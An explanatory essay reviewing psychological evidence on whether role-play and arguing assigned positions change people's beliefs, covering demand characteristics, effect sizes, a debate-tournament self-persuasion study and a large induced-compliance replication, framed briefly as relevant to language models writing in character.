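# Does playing a role change the player? Evidence from people and its bearing on language models

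## What would show that a role has changed its player?

People often behave as somebody else would. Actors play murderers, debaters argue for a side assigned by coin toss, patients in some psychotherapies rehearse being bolder than they feel, and students in training exercises play police officers or suspects. Since the 1950s, psychologists have studied whether such behaviour changes the person after the role ends. The answer matters to anyone who uses role-play to treat, teach or persuade, and now also to developers of language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These models write in character on request and are trained partly on text that models have produced.

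People who say a role changed someone can mean any of four things, and evidence for one is poor evidence for the others. Marta, an invented example, works in an office and acts in an amateur company, where the director casts her as a sergeant who torments recruits. She might be cruel on stage, as the director wanted, but as kind as ever at home. She might be short-tempered for an hour after the curtain and snap at the friend who drives her home. She might come out of the run believing, as she did not before, that harsh treatment does recruits good. Or she might be bullying the juniors at her office a year later.

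*Role enactment* means behaving as a character, advocate or office-holder would, whatever one's own views. Marta's cruelty on stage is only role enactment. A *role frame* is the instruction or shared understanding that marks behaviour as belonging to a part, and it is why the audience doesn't treat her cruelty as real. A *disposition* is a tendency to think or act in a certain way across situations, including outside the role. *Carryover* is any effect of a role that is still measurable after the role has ended. It includes brief effects that hardly amount to a disposition, such as an hour's bad temper, as well as dispositions, such as bullying at the office a year later.

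Participants can also stay in role after the performance ends. If an experimenter gives them a questionnaire in the same room, while they are still in costume, they may answer partly in character, and their answers would then be part of the performance.

### An experiment that could isolate the effect

To test whether playing a cruel sergeant makes people crueller, a researcher needs a few hundred people, randomly assigned to play either that part or a dull one, such as a sergeant who checks kit lists. Watching one player, such as Marta, isn't enough, because she may have been becoming crueller anyway. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average in everything except the part they play. The comparison group needs a part too, because playing any role means learning lines, performing in front of strangers and getting tired. If that group went home instead, it would also differ from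 the cruel sergeants in those ways.

Measurements before and after the role-play show how much each person has changed. The later measurements have to be taken outside the role-play, ideally on another day and by another investigator who seems unconnected to it and does not know who played which role. A follow-up weeks or months later distinguishes a lasting change from a temporary mood.

Some of the measures should also involve choices with consequences, such as whether to share money with a stranger or how harshly to treat a clumsy assistant outside the role-play, unlike ticking "I enjoy ordering people about" on a questionnaire. Self-report is still useful because attitudes are hard to measure without asking, but a change that appears only on questionnaires is easier to explain away.

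### Other reasons a player might look changed

Without random assignment, the obvious rival explanation is selection, in which people end up in roles that suit them. Directors cast actors who can look menacing, and people who like giving orders may be quicker to apply for jobs that let them. Carnahan and McFarland found such selection before any role had begun, in *Let's Go Directly to Jail!*, a manuscript later published as *Revisiting the Stanford prison experiment* (2007). They advertised in student newspapers in Kentucky and Tennessee, offering men $70 a day for one to two weeks. Some advertisements asked for volunteers for "a psychological study of prison life", the wording of the Stanford prison experiment of 1971. The others left out "of prison life".

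After screening out applicants with a record of mental illness, crime or repeated fighting and theft, Carnahan and McFarland had 30 volunteers for the prison study and 61 for the plain one. Before anyone had played a guard or a prisoner, the prison volunteers already scored higher on aggressiveness, authoritarianism, narcissism, Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate people) and the wish to see some groups dominate others, and lower on empathy and altruism. The gaps were modest, at most 0.68 of a point per question on a five-point scale.

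Random assignment solves only part of this problem. It makes the tormentors and the kit-checkers alike at the start, so any difference between them at the end, beyond what chance would produce, comes from the roles they played. It does not show that the same role would have had the same effect on people who never answered the advertisement. How much that matters is in dispute. Carnahan and McFarland did not run a mock prison, and they conceded that they could not know how their volunteers would have behaved in one. Haney and Zimbardo, two of the Stanford experimenters, published a critique. In *A situation's first powers are attracting volunteers and selecting participants*, McFarland and Carnahan (2009) still argued that the Stanford study had paid too little attention to who chooses to enter a situation.

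Participants also try to be helpful. Orne (1962), in *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment*, argued that volunteers want a study to succeed, so they look for hints of what the investigator hopes to find and act on them, often without quite knowing it. He called these hints *demand characteristics*. In informal trials with three or four people at a time, his laboratory tried to find a task so dull that volunteers would refuse to do it, and failed. Volunteers added up random digits for hours. They also spent hours following instructions on a card to tear each finished sheet into at least 32 pieces and start another, and afterwards they explained that it must have been an endurance test.

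Orne then showed that hints alone could produce effects that psychologists had attributed to sensory deprivation. They had reported that long isolation with little to see or hear disturbed people's performance on various tests. Orne put volunteers for four hours in a well-lit room with comfortable chairs, iced water and a sandwich, without depriving their senses. Some had a red panic button, while the others had no button and were told they were the control group. On 13 of 14 measures, the two groups differed in the direction expected from sensory deprivation, though only six of the differences passed even a lenient statistical test. Hints may also explain results in studies of roles. Banuazizi and Movahedi argued in 1975 that the Stanford guards had been acting out what they thought the experimenters wanted.

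However, people who guess the hypothesis do not always act to confirm it. In *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments*, Woodley, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues (2026) asked 751 people to divide a real dollar with a stranger, and told a third of them that the researchers expected generosity. In that group, 57 percent thought the hypothesis was that people would give a large share, against 14 percent of those who got no hint. Yet the two groups gave nearly the same amount, 35 cents on average against 32, a difference that chance could easily produce. People may even act against the hypothesis. Woodley and colleagues cite an experiment in which habitual players of violent video games played down their aggression when they believed that researchers wanted to link it to the games.

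Measuring people before and after a role is sensible, but it makes the problem of demand worse. Orne remarked that when a test comes twice with a treatment in between, "even the dullest college student" knows that somebody expects a change. A researcher can reduce the problem by giving the first test weeks earlier as part of a seemingly separate study, or by giving it to only half of the participants. Orne also proposed describing the whole procedure to people who do not go through it and asking them to respond as though they had. If their answers match those of the real participants, demand alone may explain the result. Carnahan and McFarland ran a version of this check on their own result. They asked 149 students to imagine applying for either the prison study or the plain one, and the two groups did not differ on any of the seven traits. That makes it less likely that the real applicants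 had merely been describing the sort of person they thought researchers wanted for a prison study.

Practice can also give people a skill without making them more inclined to use it. An actor who trains with a pickpocket for a film can steal a wallet afterwards, but this doesn't show that he wants to. If Marta were asked to be as intimidating as possible, she would do much better after six weeks, but we would learn nothing about her character from that. People can convincingly act out a state they are not in. When Orne told people who were unable to enter hypnosis to fake it, they deceived even well-trained hypnotists. The way to tell a skill from an inclination is to watch what people do when nobody has asked for the behaviour and doing something else would be just as easy.

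### How large is the effect?

One experimenter measures hostility on a 100-point scale and another counts cents, so comparing them takes a common unit. The usual one is the *standardised difference*, or *d*: the difference between the means of two groups divided by the standard deviation, which describes how widely individual scores spread around their mean. Say that after the play the tormentors average 54 on a hostility scale and the kit-checkers 50, with a standard deviation of 10 in each group. Then

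d = (54 − 50) / 10 = 0.4

If the scores follow a bell curve, about 66 percent of the tormentors are more hostile than the average kit-checker, compared with 50 percent if the part had no effect. A randomly chosen tormentor will be more hostile than a randomly chosen kit-checker about 61 times in 100, so the groups overlap a great deal. With a standard deviation of 20, the same four-point difference would give a *d* of only 0.2.

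The psychologist Jacob Cohen suggested calling an effect size (*d*) of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Researchers widely use these labels, but according to *A tutorial for calculating field-specific effect size distributions*, he offered them as a last resort for people planning a study. How much an effect matters also depends on what was measured, so a *d* of 0.2 in how often people hit each other would matter more than a *d* of 0.8 in how much they like a style of music.

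Published values of *d* tend to be too high, largely because a small study of a small effect can reach statistical significance only by overestimating it. Chance alone makes two group means differ, and the difference tends to be larger when the groups are small. With *n* people in each group, the random error in a small *d* is roughly √(2/*n*), and by convention a result counts as significant when it is at least about twice that error. *Enhancing Statistical Inference in Psychological Research via Prospective and Retrospective Design Analysis* (Altoè, Bertoldo and colleagues, 2020) works through a case in which the true *d* is 0.20 and each group has 33 people. The error is then about 0.25, so only results beyond 0.49 are significant, and an accurate estimate would not be. The study has a 13 percent chance of producing a significant result, and significant estimates are on average about three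 times too large. Two percent of them have the wrong sign.

If journals publish only the significant results, readers see only the overestimates. With 400 people in each group, the threshold for significance falls to about 0.14, and a study would detect a true effect of 0.2 about four times in five.

Something similar seems to have happened across the social sciences. In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), a large team repeated tests of 274 positive findings from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018. Counted by paper, 49 percent of the findings held up. The median effect fell from a correlation of 0.25 to 0.10, which for two equal groups means a drop in *d* from about 0.5 to about 0.2. Exaggeration in the original papers does not account for all of the drop. The team chose only positive findings, which will shrink somewhat when retested,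 and a replication can itself go wrong.

The evidence is mixed on whether preregistration, in which researchers publish their plan before they collect data, reduces inflated effects. In *The Meaningfulness of Effect Sizes in Psychological Research*, the preregistered studies had markedly smaller effects than the rest, with a median correlation of 0.16. Van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues (2023), in *Preregistration in practice*, compared 193 preregistered studies with 193 related ones and found no such difference. Much of the best-known research on roles dates from the 1950s to the 1970s, long before psychologists began preregistering studies, so it is safer to treat its figures as probably too high.

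The effect of demand characteristics can be measured in the same unit. *A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics* pooled 252 effects from 52 studies in which experimenters deliberately varied hints about the hypothesis. On average, the hints moved responses towards the hypothesis by 0.21 (on *g*, a close relative of *d*), but the prediction interval for a single effect ran from −0.46 to 0.89. Woodley and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,252 online participants and estimated the effect to be mostly below 0.20. They also note that demand effects have been larger in person than online, and that in one set of economic games, asking for a behaviour as a favour shifted it by between 0.23 and 1.06.

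Role-play usually happens face to face, and its purpose is often easy to guess, so the higher figures are probably the more relevant ones. A *d* of 0.2 on a questionnaire given straight after the role is therefore very weak evidence that the role changed the player. It would be good evidence if it came from several hundred people, a month later, on a measure that cost them money.

### Ways a role might work on its player

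An effect that survived all of this would still need an explanation, and psychologists have proposed several. Someone given a uniform and a title may come to identify with the group they represent and adopt what she believes are its values. An actor who spends weeks imagining a character's thoughts may distinguish less clearly between those thoughts and her own. Rehearsal makes a behaviour easier and more automatic, so the person responds with it sooner the next time it fits the situation.

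The other proposals concern how people interpret their own behaviour. In *self-perception*, people infer their attitudes from their behaviour, as an observer would, so Marta might conclude from her shouting that she is a harsh person. *Cognitive dissonance* is the discomfort of holding inconsistent beliefs or of acting against one's beliefs, and a person can relieve it by changing her beliefs to fit what she has done. *Self-persuasion* is a change in one's beliefs caused by producing arguments for a position. It could follow from *counter-attitudinal advocacy*, which means arguing for a position one does not hold, if the speaker thinks of reasons she had never considered and finds them good. Self-persuasion is also the easiest of the three to study, since it needs only a topic and about fifteen minutes.

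## Does arguing for an assigned position change what people believe?

Psychologists first tested this with short talks. After watching debaters who had to defend positions they disagreed with, Irving Janis and Bert King suspected that saying something aloud helps a person believe it. In their 1954 experiment, which Joseph describes in *Effects of Emotional Role-Playing in Modifying Study Habits and Attitude*, participants estimated how many commercial cinemas would be open in three years, how much meat would be available that year and when somebody would find a cure for the common cold. About a month later, some participants presented arguments on these questions to others, while a comparison group only took in the same arguments. Everyone gave new estimates at the end of the session.

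The speakers changed their estimates about cinemas and meat more than the comparison group did. The two groups changed about equally on the common cold, although speakers who had changed their estimate tended to be more confident in the new one. Everybody met the same arguments, so the first two results suggest that presenting a case has an effect beyond that of hearing it. But these beliefs were easy to shift, since few people have a settled view on how many cinemas there will be in three years. Janis and King also asked for the new estimates soon after the talk.

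If people persuade themselves by thinking of reasons, speakers who improvise an argument should change their beliefs more than speakers who read one from a script, because only the improvisers have to think of reasons. King and Janis compared improvised with non-improvised role-playing in 1956. Greenwald (1969), in *The Open-Mindedness of the Counterattitudinal Role Player*, cites them on the idea that people accept an argument more readily when they believe they thought of it themselves.

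*Effect of situational and personality variables on improvisation and attitude change* reports another experiment, which doesn't fully fit that idea. Participants made speeches against their own views, and those with a strong need for approval tended strongly to improvise. Yet their attitudes changed less than those of people who cared little for approval. Improvising is evidently not enough to change attitudes, though it may still help, since the two groups also differ in other ways.

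Greenwald's own experiment suggests that people's opinions can shift before they argue for a position. He asked 50 students whether a college education should be general or specialised, arbitrarily assigned each to write in support of one side, and had them judge whether ten short arguments were valid. Then he asked for their opinion again and sent them away without collecting an essay. On a 20-point scale where higher scores favour specialised education, students who expected to argue for it averaged 12.0, while those who expected to argue for general education averaged 9.4.

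How the students judged the ten arguments may help explain the result. Those who expected to defend their own view mostly accepted the arguments for it and rejected the others. Another 48 students, who weren't expecting to write an essay, did the same, though less strongly. Students who expected to argue against their own view accepted about as many arguments on one side as on the other. The assignment seems to have made them fairer than people usually are. Other psychologists called this "biased scanning", which Greenwald found odd because the biased people were those defending what they already thought.

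He also worried about demand characteristics. In an earlier version with 66 students, the instructions linked the ten or so arguments to the essay students were about to write, and the assigned side affected their judgements more strongly. When he told students to judge each argument on its merits, whichever side it supported, the effect shrank but did not disappear.

### Debaters who argue for a side chosen at random

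University debaters argue for assigned sides before judges several times a year, and they badly want to win. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022) studied them in *Self-Persuasion* to test whether the effect exists outside the laboratory. The study covered 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international tournaments, two in person (Munich and Rotterdam) and two online (Amsterdam and the London School of Economics).

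In each debate, two teams of two argue for a motion, as the *proposition*, and two teams argue against it, as the *opposition*. The organisers assign the sides at random and announce the motion, then the debaters have 15 minutes to prepare without looking anything up. The debate takes about an hour. Schwardmann and colleagues questioned the debaters at the start of the tournament, between the preparation and the first speech, and after the debate but before the judges announced the result.

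One of the 19 motions was "This House regrets the EU's introduction of the freedom of movement". Debaters had to say how likely it was that more than 35 percent of Britons interviewed for a 2018 Eurobarometer survey saw more disadvantages than advantages for the UK in the Schengen Area, Europe's passport-free travel zone. That result would help the proposition, so an answer of 60 percent counted as 60 for agreement with the proposition. Another question, from the online appendix to *Self-Persuasion*, was whether a much-cited 2012 article had found that immigration raised British wages at both the bottom and the top. That finding would help the opposition, so the same answer counted as 40.

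Debaters also estimated the chance that proposition teams would come first in at least half of the other debates on the same motion. The researchers excluded each debater's own room to separate debaters' confidence in the case from their confidence in themselves. Finally, the debaters split as much as €10 between a neutral charity and one connected with the motion, in this case a group campaigning for free movement.

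Answers to the first two kinds of question could win a prize. If *r* is the percentage a debater reports, and *R* is 1 when the statement is true and 0 when it is false, then

chance of winning = 1 − (*R* − *r*/100)²

Under this rule, a debater has the best chance of winning the prize if she reports what she believes. If she thinks a statement is 63 percent likely to be true, she has a 76.7 percent chance of winning if she reports 63, but only a 69.9 percent chance if she exaggerates to 89.

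At the start of the tournament, before anyone knew the motions, the debaters who would later speak for the proposition and the opposition gave the same answers on average. Fifteen minutes of preparation were enough to make the two groups' average answers differ.

| Measure | Gap between the sides before the debate | Gap after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in facts that suit the proposition | 7.2 points | 5.1 points |
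| Confidence that the proposition wins elsewhere | 5.9 points | 7.9 points (online tournaments only) |
| Donation, on a scale of nine steps | 0.1 of a step | 0.2 of a step |

Before the debate, the gaps in beliefs and confidence were 0.26 and 0.23 standard deviations, small by Cohen's labels but far too large to be chance. The gap in donations was 0.05, which chance could easily have produced. The donation gap was clearer at the two in-person tournaments, at about 0.28 of a step, and absent online. Schwardmann and colleagues suspect that online debaters rushed the donation question because it was the last and most complicated item and nobody was supervising them. This explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the result.

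The seven points are the gap between the two sides, so a typical debater moved less than that. At the online tournaments, the judges, who had no side to argue, answered the same factual questions. Their average was 54.6, between the opposition's 51.5 and the proposition's 60.5.

The effect also varied a lot by motion. On freedom of movement, the gap in factual beliefs was 0.45 standard deviations, while the gap in confidence was only 0.09. On a motion about hiring private military companies to fight terrorists, the factual gap was 0.83, but confidence leaned slightly against the assigned side. Each motion had about 117 answers, which puts the random error in each figure near 0.2, so some of the variation between motions is noise. Schwardmann and colleagues estimate that about 62 percent of the variation in factual beliefs reflects real differences between motions. An experimenter who tested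 only one motion could have found a large effect or none.

### An hour with the other side

Hearing the opposing case for an hour did not measurably bring the two sides back together. None of the changes from before the debate to after it were larger than chance could produce, and the study had about an 80% chance of detecting a halving of the gap in factual beliefs.

Debaters did learn some of the other side's arguments, though, and at the online tournaments the number they could name rose from 2.8 to 3.5. Their factual beliefs also became less tied to their politics. Before the debate, people whose left-right leanings matched the proposition rated factual claims that supported it 4.6 points more likely to be true than other debaters did. Afterwards, the difference was only 1.4 points. Many of them had just spent an hour arguing against their own politics, so the debate weakened the influence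 of their leanings while continuing to reinforce the side they were assigned.

Larger prizes made no clear difference to the debaters' bias. At the online tournaments, the researchers randomly set each prize at €5 or €50. The gap in factual beliefs was about the same with either prize. The gap in confidence fell from 9.0 points to about 5.0 with the larger prize, but that drop could be due to chance, so the experiment doesn't settle whether people are more careful about their confidence when more money is at stake. The debaters' bias reduced their chance of winning a prize to about 65 percent, compared with 69 percent for the judges, an average loss of about €2 when the prize was €50.

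Experience seemed to reduce the bias in factual beliefs. Debaters with more than the median years of experience had a gap of 4.1 points, compared with 10.0 for the others, and the most successful debaters at big tournaments showed a similar pattern. But their confidence was as biased as everyone else's, at about six points. Experience wasn't randomly assigned, so it's possible that people who are harder to sway stay in debating longer. The debating community evidently knows about these biases, since the judges, most of whom had debated themselves, predicted the gap in confidence almost exactly and overestimated the one in factual beliefs by about a third.

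Demand characteristics are a smaller worry here than in most studies of roles. Competitive debaters expect to be assigned a side, so the assignment doesn't suggest what the researchers want, and the draw is public, so debaters can't take it as a sign that the researchers favor one side. When Schwardmann and colleagues asked debaters at the end to guess the purpose of the research, 19 percent of those who answered came close. Excluding them barely changed the gaps before the debate, which were 6.9 points in factual beliefs and 5.7 in confidence.

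A more serious limitation is that debaters were never asked whether they now regretted freedom of movement. Their estimates of the evidence and of which case would win shifted. Their donations, the closest measure of what they valued, shifted least. A debater could leave the tournament thinking the facts favored her side slightly more than she had before, and still vote the same way.

### Why laboratory effects look larger

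Schwardmann and colleagues compared their results with seven earlier laboratory experiments in which people had a reason to persuade somebody. The average effect was 0.87 standard deviations in those experiments and 0.18 across the three measures at the tournaments (beliefs, confidence and donations), or about 21 percent as large. Without donations, the tournament average is about 0.25, or 28 percent of the laboratory average.

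Part of the difference may come from what the seven experiments measured. In two of them, participants gave financial advice with a commission at stake, and in another two they had to convince others that they had done well on a test. Mock negotiations are closer to debating. Thompson and Loewenstein (1992) had 40 people bargain over a wage, as the union or as management, and the two sides' ideas of a fair wage differed by 0.78 standard deviations. In a mock trial with 160 people, Loewenstein and colleagues (1993) found that the two sides' views of a fair settlement differed by 1.09 standard deviations.

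Babcock and colleagues (1995) used a mock trial to find out when the bias arises. All 94 participants read the case and negotiated a settlement in pairs, but some learned their side before reading and others after. Pairs who knew their sides before reading disagreed more about what would be fair, by 1.09 standard deviations, and more about what the judge would award, by 0.93. Everyone had the same facts and the same negotiation, so the additional disagreement came from knowing their side while reading.

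When Hippel and Hoeppner repeated this experiment in 2019, the two differences were 0.65 and 0.39, on average about half the original effect but still larger than the effect at the tournaments. Effects also shrank when researchers repeated other social science studies, as described earlier, and the smaller effect here is a reason to think that the laboratory average of 0.87 is too high. Schwardmann and colleagues suggest publication bias as one cause. They also suspect that laboratory researchers choose and pilot tasks that leave room for the effect, while tournament organisers pick motions with good arguments on both sides.

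Debaters differ from the professionals whose incentives they share. They averaged 21 years old, had been debating for about two and a half years, and might have to argue in the next round for the side they would normally oppose. A trial lawyer may spend years on one case, or a whole career on one kind of client. We can't tell from the tournaments whether that makes self-persuasion stronger, because the lawyer never has to switch sides, or weaker, because she learns to keep her own opinion separate from the case she argues.

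### Searching on one side

The simplest explanation of all these results is that people search unevenly for arguments and then forget that they did. Suppose a debater, Lena, has to defend freedom of movement, and there are ten good arguments on each side. She spends twelve of her fifteen minutes looking for arguments for her own side and finds four. She spends the other three guessing what her opponents will say and finds one. When a researcher then asks her which side has the better case, she says hers, because she has found four good arguments for it and only one against it.

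Lena's search made sense, because her job was to make a speech. Her honest mistake is to treat the arguments she found as a fair sample of those that exist. To correct for it, she would have to realize that she found only one opposing argument because she had hardly looked, and people are often bad at allowing for evidence they never looked for.

The tournament data support the idea that debaters search unevenly for arguments. After preparing, they could name, on average, almost one more argument for their own side than for the other, and about half an argument more that they considered very strong. It is harder to test whether the uneven search caused the bias in belief.

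Schwardmann and colleagues estimated how much of the effect of a debater's assigned side passes through her arguments. They calculated how much her side changed the share of her arguments that favoured the proposition, then multiplied this by how much beliefs varied with that share among people on the same side. For confidence, the result was 2.6 of the 5.9 points, or 44 percent. For factual beliefs it was 1.0 of 7.2 points, or 14 percent, which is too small to distinguish from zero. For donations it was 58 percent, but that figure means very little because the total effect on donations might itself be zero.

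Even the result for confidence depends on an assumption that random assignment cannot guarantee. The organisers randomly chose each debater's side, but not how many arguments she would find. If Lena had found her side convincing from the start, that belief might have led her to think of more arguments for it. Among people on the same side, the share of arguments and factual beliefs were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.06, which the researchers take as a sign that the assumption is reasonable. But the weak correlation also counts against the theory, because if one-sided searching shifted beliefs about the facts, the debaters with the most lopsided lists should have had the most lopsided beliefs.

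This makes some sense given the questions. Lena can reasonably judge whether her side will win by how many arguments she can think of, but that doesn't help her much in estimating how many Britons disliked the Schengen Area in 2018. She has to guess, and something other than the number of arguments must be biasing her guess.

The results from Greenwald's students suggest that taking a side may change how people judge evidence as well as which evidence they look for. Greenwald's account and Lena's story both predict a gap between the two sides, but they differ on whether that gap is an error. If arguing against their own view only made people fairer, debaters should have been at least as accurate as people with no side to argue, but they were less accurate than the judges. This suggests that the debaters had exchanged one bias for another, although the judges were also more experienced, which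 may explain some of the difference.

### Deceiving oneself to persuade others

William von Hippel and Robert Trivers proposed a less innocent explanation in 2011. People who say things they don't believe tend to give themselves away, for instance by seeming nervous. Someone who believes her own case has no disbelief to hide, so she is more convincing. On this view, Lena comes to believe in her side because believing it will help her win, and the uneven list of arguments helps convince her.

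Two experiments on test scores fit this account. In one, with 688 participants, people who knew they would have to convince others that they had scored high were more confident of it, by 0.31 standard deviations, than people who did not know. In the other, with 600 participants, people who had already tried to convince others in writing thought they had done better, by 0.11 standard deviations, than people who did not know about the task. The second result fits Lena's story equally well, because those people had just made a case for themselves.

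The tournaments offered a way to check whether belief helps debaters. Because sides were assigned at random, some debaters happened to get one that already suited their view of the facts, and if von Hippel and Trivers are right, they should speak better. The judges did score them slightly higher, but the difference is statistically significant only by a lenient standard, and Schwardmann and colleagues call it no more than indicative. Even a solid result would show only that belief is useful, not that people acquire beliefs for that reason, and the researchers say their experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

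Some of the other evidence favours the plainer explanation, that knowing their side changes how people take in the evidence. If self-persuasion wins debates, the most successful debaters should do plenty of it, but they persuaded themselves of factual claims about half as much as the rest did. Babcock's mock trial is stronger evidence. Everyone in it was about to negotiate and so had the same reason to deceive themselves, yet the pairs who read the case before learning their sides were less biased. A defender of von Hippel and Trivers could answer that it's harder to fool yourself about facts you have already read with an open mind. But then their theory also depends on how people first take in the evidence, and that could produce most of the effect without anyone deceiving themselves for advantage.

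Cognitive dissonance is an unlikely explanation for the results from either Greenwald's students or the debaters, since other people chose their sides for them. Greenwald thought it unlikely that students who had no choice, and had not yet written anything, felt the discomfort that the theory requires.

None of these experimenters followed people for long. Janis and King measured opinions within the session, as did Greenwald. At the online tournaments, Schwardmann and colleagues repeated their opening factual questions on the second day, and the gap was still 4.1 points, about 80 percent of its size right after the debates. The gap was similar when they excluded the one round held that day, so the effect lasted overnight and through at least one debate on another subject. They could not contact the debaters after that.

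The experiment on speeches and the need for approval measured attitudes again after two weeks, and people who cared little for approval had still changed more than the others. Greenwald also cites two studies from the late 1960s in which persuasion through role-playing outlasted persuasion through listening or reading. One of them was a follow-up of smokers who had acted out an emotional scene. The tournament experiments, in which debaters argued one side for an hour, measured attitudes no later than the following day.

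## Does it matter whether people chose to argue against their own view?

Neither Greenwald's students nor the debaters chose their sides, so if cognitive dissonance changes people's minds, their views should have stayed the same. Suppose Priya, a student who opposes higher tuition fees, chooses to write an essay in favour of them. Leon Festinger, who proposed the theory in 1957, would expect her to relieve the discomfort of arguing against her own view by deciding that higher fees might not be so bad. If a professor had ordered her to write the essay, or had paid her well for it, she could explain to herself why she wrote it without changing her mind.

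A role frame should work like the professor's order. Marta can tell herself that she bullied the recruits because the play required it. So if roles change people through dissonance, those who can say "I was only playing a part" should change little. If roles change people through self-persuasion, they should change anyway, because a good argument for higher fees is just as good when somebody ordered Priya to think of it. Researchers can therefore learn how advocacy changes minds by varying how free people feel to refuse.

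### A dollar for a lie

*Cognitive Dissonance*, by Buttlar, Solovjeva and colleagues, describes a 1959 experiment in which Festinger and James Carlsmith gave participants a boring task. The experimenters then paid some of them either $1 or $20 to tell the next participant that it was interesting. Afterwards, the people who had received $1 were more likely to say that the task really was interesting, while those who had received $20 did not change their opinions. Many psychologists at the time would have expected the larger reward to have the larger effect. Festinger and Carlsmith argued that $20 is a good enough reason to lie and $1 is not, so the people who received $1 had to find another way to make sense of what they had said.

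In 1967, Darwyn Linder, Joel Cooper and Edward Jones varied how much they paid students to write an essay against their own view, and also whether the students could decline. The smaller payment changed attitudes more among students who were free to decline, as it had for Festinger and Carlsmith, but the larger payment changed them more among students who had no choice. Pay seemed to serve as an excuse for writing the essay only when students could have refused.

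Later researchers mostly dropped the money and varied only whether students had a choice, in a procedure called *induced compliance*. A student writes in favour of an unpopular policy, often believing that a university committee is considering it. The experimenter reminds half of the students that they are free to refuse and simply tells the rest to start. The students with a choice usually ended up closer to the position they had defended.

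### An explanation without discomfort

Daryl Bem argued in the 1960s that self-perception could explain these results without assuming that the speakers felt any discomfort. If someone praises a task for $1, a stranger will assume that she liked it. If she was paid $20, the stranger can learn very little from her praise. Bem thought that the speakers drew the same conclusions about themselves. He tested this by describing the experiment to people who had not taken part, and their guesses about the participants' opinions followed the same pattern as the real answers. Orne recommended a similar check for demand characteristics, so Bem's result also leaves open the possibility that the participants gave the answers they thought the experimenters wanted.

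Festinger and Bem both expected pay and orders to prevent attitude change, Festinger because they remove the discomfort and Bem because they make the behaviour uninformative. Experiments that varied only pay or choice could not show which of them was right, so researchers tried to interfere with the discomfort itself.

In 1974, Mark Zanna and Cooper gave people an inactive pill before asking them to write against their own view. They told some people that the pill would make them tense, some that it would relax them, and others that it would have no side effects. Someone who expects a pill to make them tense can blame it for any unease about the essay, and then has no reason to change their mind. Having a choice about writing the essay made little difference to the attitudes of people who expected to be tense. It made more difference for those who expected no side effects, and the most for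 those who expected to feel relaxed and so could not blame the pill for any unease. If people had been inferring their views from their own behaviour, the pill should not have made any difference.

In 1977, Russell Fazio, Zanna and Cooper concluded that self-perception explains attitude change when people mildly exaggerate their own views, and dissonance explains it when they argue against them. Some of their participants defended a position slightly more extreme than their own, which they still found acceptable, and others defended one they rejected. Some people in each group could blame their unease on the booth they sat in. This removed the attitude change among those who had defended a position they rejected, but not among the others.

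This resolution was neat, but the studies behind it were small. Zanna and Cooper had 70 participants in seven conditions, and Fazio and colleagues had 48 in six. With ten people in each group, the standard error of a small *d* is about 0.45, so two groups have to differ by roughly 0.9 for the difference to be significant. Showing that an effect is present in one pair of groups and absent in another requires even more people.

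The rest of the field was not much better. *When Replication Fails* (Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues, 2024) collected 104 induced-compliance studies from more than 50 years in which researchers varied how much choice people had about writing an essay. The studies averaged 17 people per condition, and the largest had 70. A study needs 86 people per condition to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a *d* of 0.43, which is about the average effect in published social psychology. None of the studies was preregistered.

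Two research teams have pooled results from induced-compliance experiments. Kenworthy and colleagues found an average effect of *d* = 0.81 in 2011, and Kim and colleagues found 0.51 in 2014. Both estimates are probably too high, because averaging small studies doesn't remove publication bias.

### Thirty-nine laboratories

In *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (2024), Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues set out to test the effect of choice with enough people to get a clear answer. They based their study on a 1983 experiment by Robert Croyle and Cooper, in which students wrote about banning alcohol on campus. That experiment had ten people in each condition and an effect size of 2.40, several times larger than is typical in social psychology. Outside experts approved the new design and analysis before anyone collected data. Vaidis and colleagues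 calculated that they needed 1,760 people for a 95 percent chance of getting all four of their main results if the true effect sizes were only 0.20 and 0.25. They recruited 4,898 students at 39 laboratories in 19 countries.

At all but two laboratories, students first answered a short questionnaire, usually at least a week before the main session. One question asked how far they agreed, from 1 to 9, that their university should raise tuition fees. (Students at a Norwegian laboratory considered harder exams instead, and those at an Iranian one considered classes at six in the morning.) In the main session, students read that a committee was considering a substantial increase and wanted arguments on both sides, but already had enough against, so they were to write only arguments in favour. They also read that the committee would base its decision on what they and other students sent.

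Each student then called the experimenter over. In the low-choice group, the experimenter told students to begin. In the high-choice group, the experimenter said that taking part was voluntary and "completely up to you" and waited for them to agree. These students then signed a form, on which they also said whether the committee could have their arguments. A third group had the same choice but wrote about other policies that future committees should examine. Everyone had up to five minutes to write three short paragraphs and then rated the fee increase again.

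Vaidis and colleagues excluded students who had guessed the purpose of the study or who didn't expect to be at the same university the following year. They also dropped a laboratory that had lost 55 percent of its participants. That left 3,822 people.

| Average on a scale from 1 to 9 | Essay for the increase, high choice | Essay for the increase, low choice | Essay on another topic, high choice |
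|---|---|---|---|
| How free they felt to refuse | 6.50 | 4.44 | 6.91 |
| Support for the increase, weeks before | 1.60 | 1.66 | 1.62 |
| Support for the increase, after writing | 2.60 | 2.66 | 2.14 |
| Change, among those asked twice | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.47 |

The reminder made students feel freer to refuse, by about two points (*d* = 0.77), but it made no difference to what they thought about fees. The high-choice writers were very slightly less favourable than the low-choice writers (*d* = −0.03, 95% CI −0.10 to 0.04). Even the upper end of that interval is less than a tenth of the smaller of the two pooled estimates.

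The result held when Vaidis and colleagues measured the change in each student's answers, when they averaged four questions about the policy, and when they left out people who had refused to write or had ignored the instructions. Older studies routinely left such people out, which may have produced some of the effect of choice. The students who most dislike a policy are the most likely to refuse to defend it, and more of them will refuse if someone has just reminded them that they can. Dropping them leaves a high-choice group with milder opinions, which are easier to shift. In the replication, dropping these people removed 11 percent of the high-choice writers and 6 percent of the low-choice writers, but the difference between the two groups was still only 0.015.

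### Half a point less opposed

Writing the essay did make a difference. Students who argued for higher fees under high choice were more favourable to them than students who wrote about something else (*d* = 0.26). Vaidis and colleagues found no clear sign that the effects varied between laboratories.

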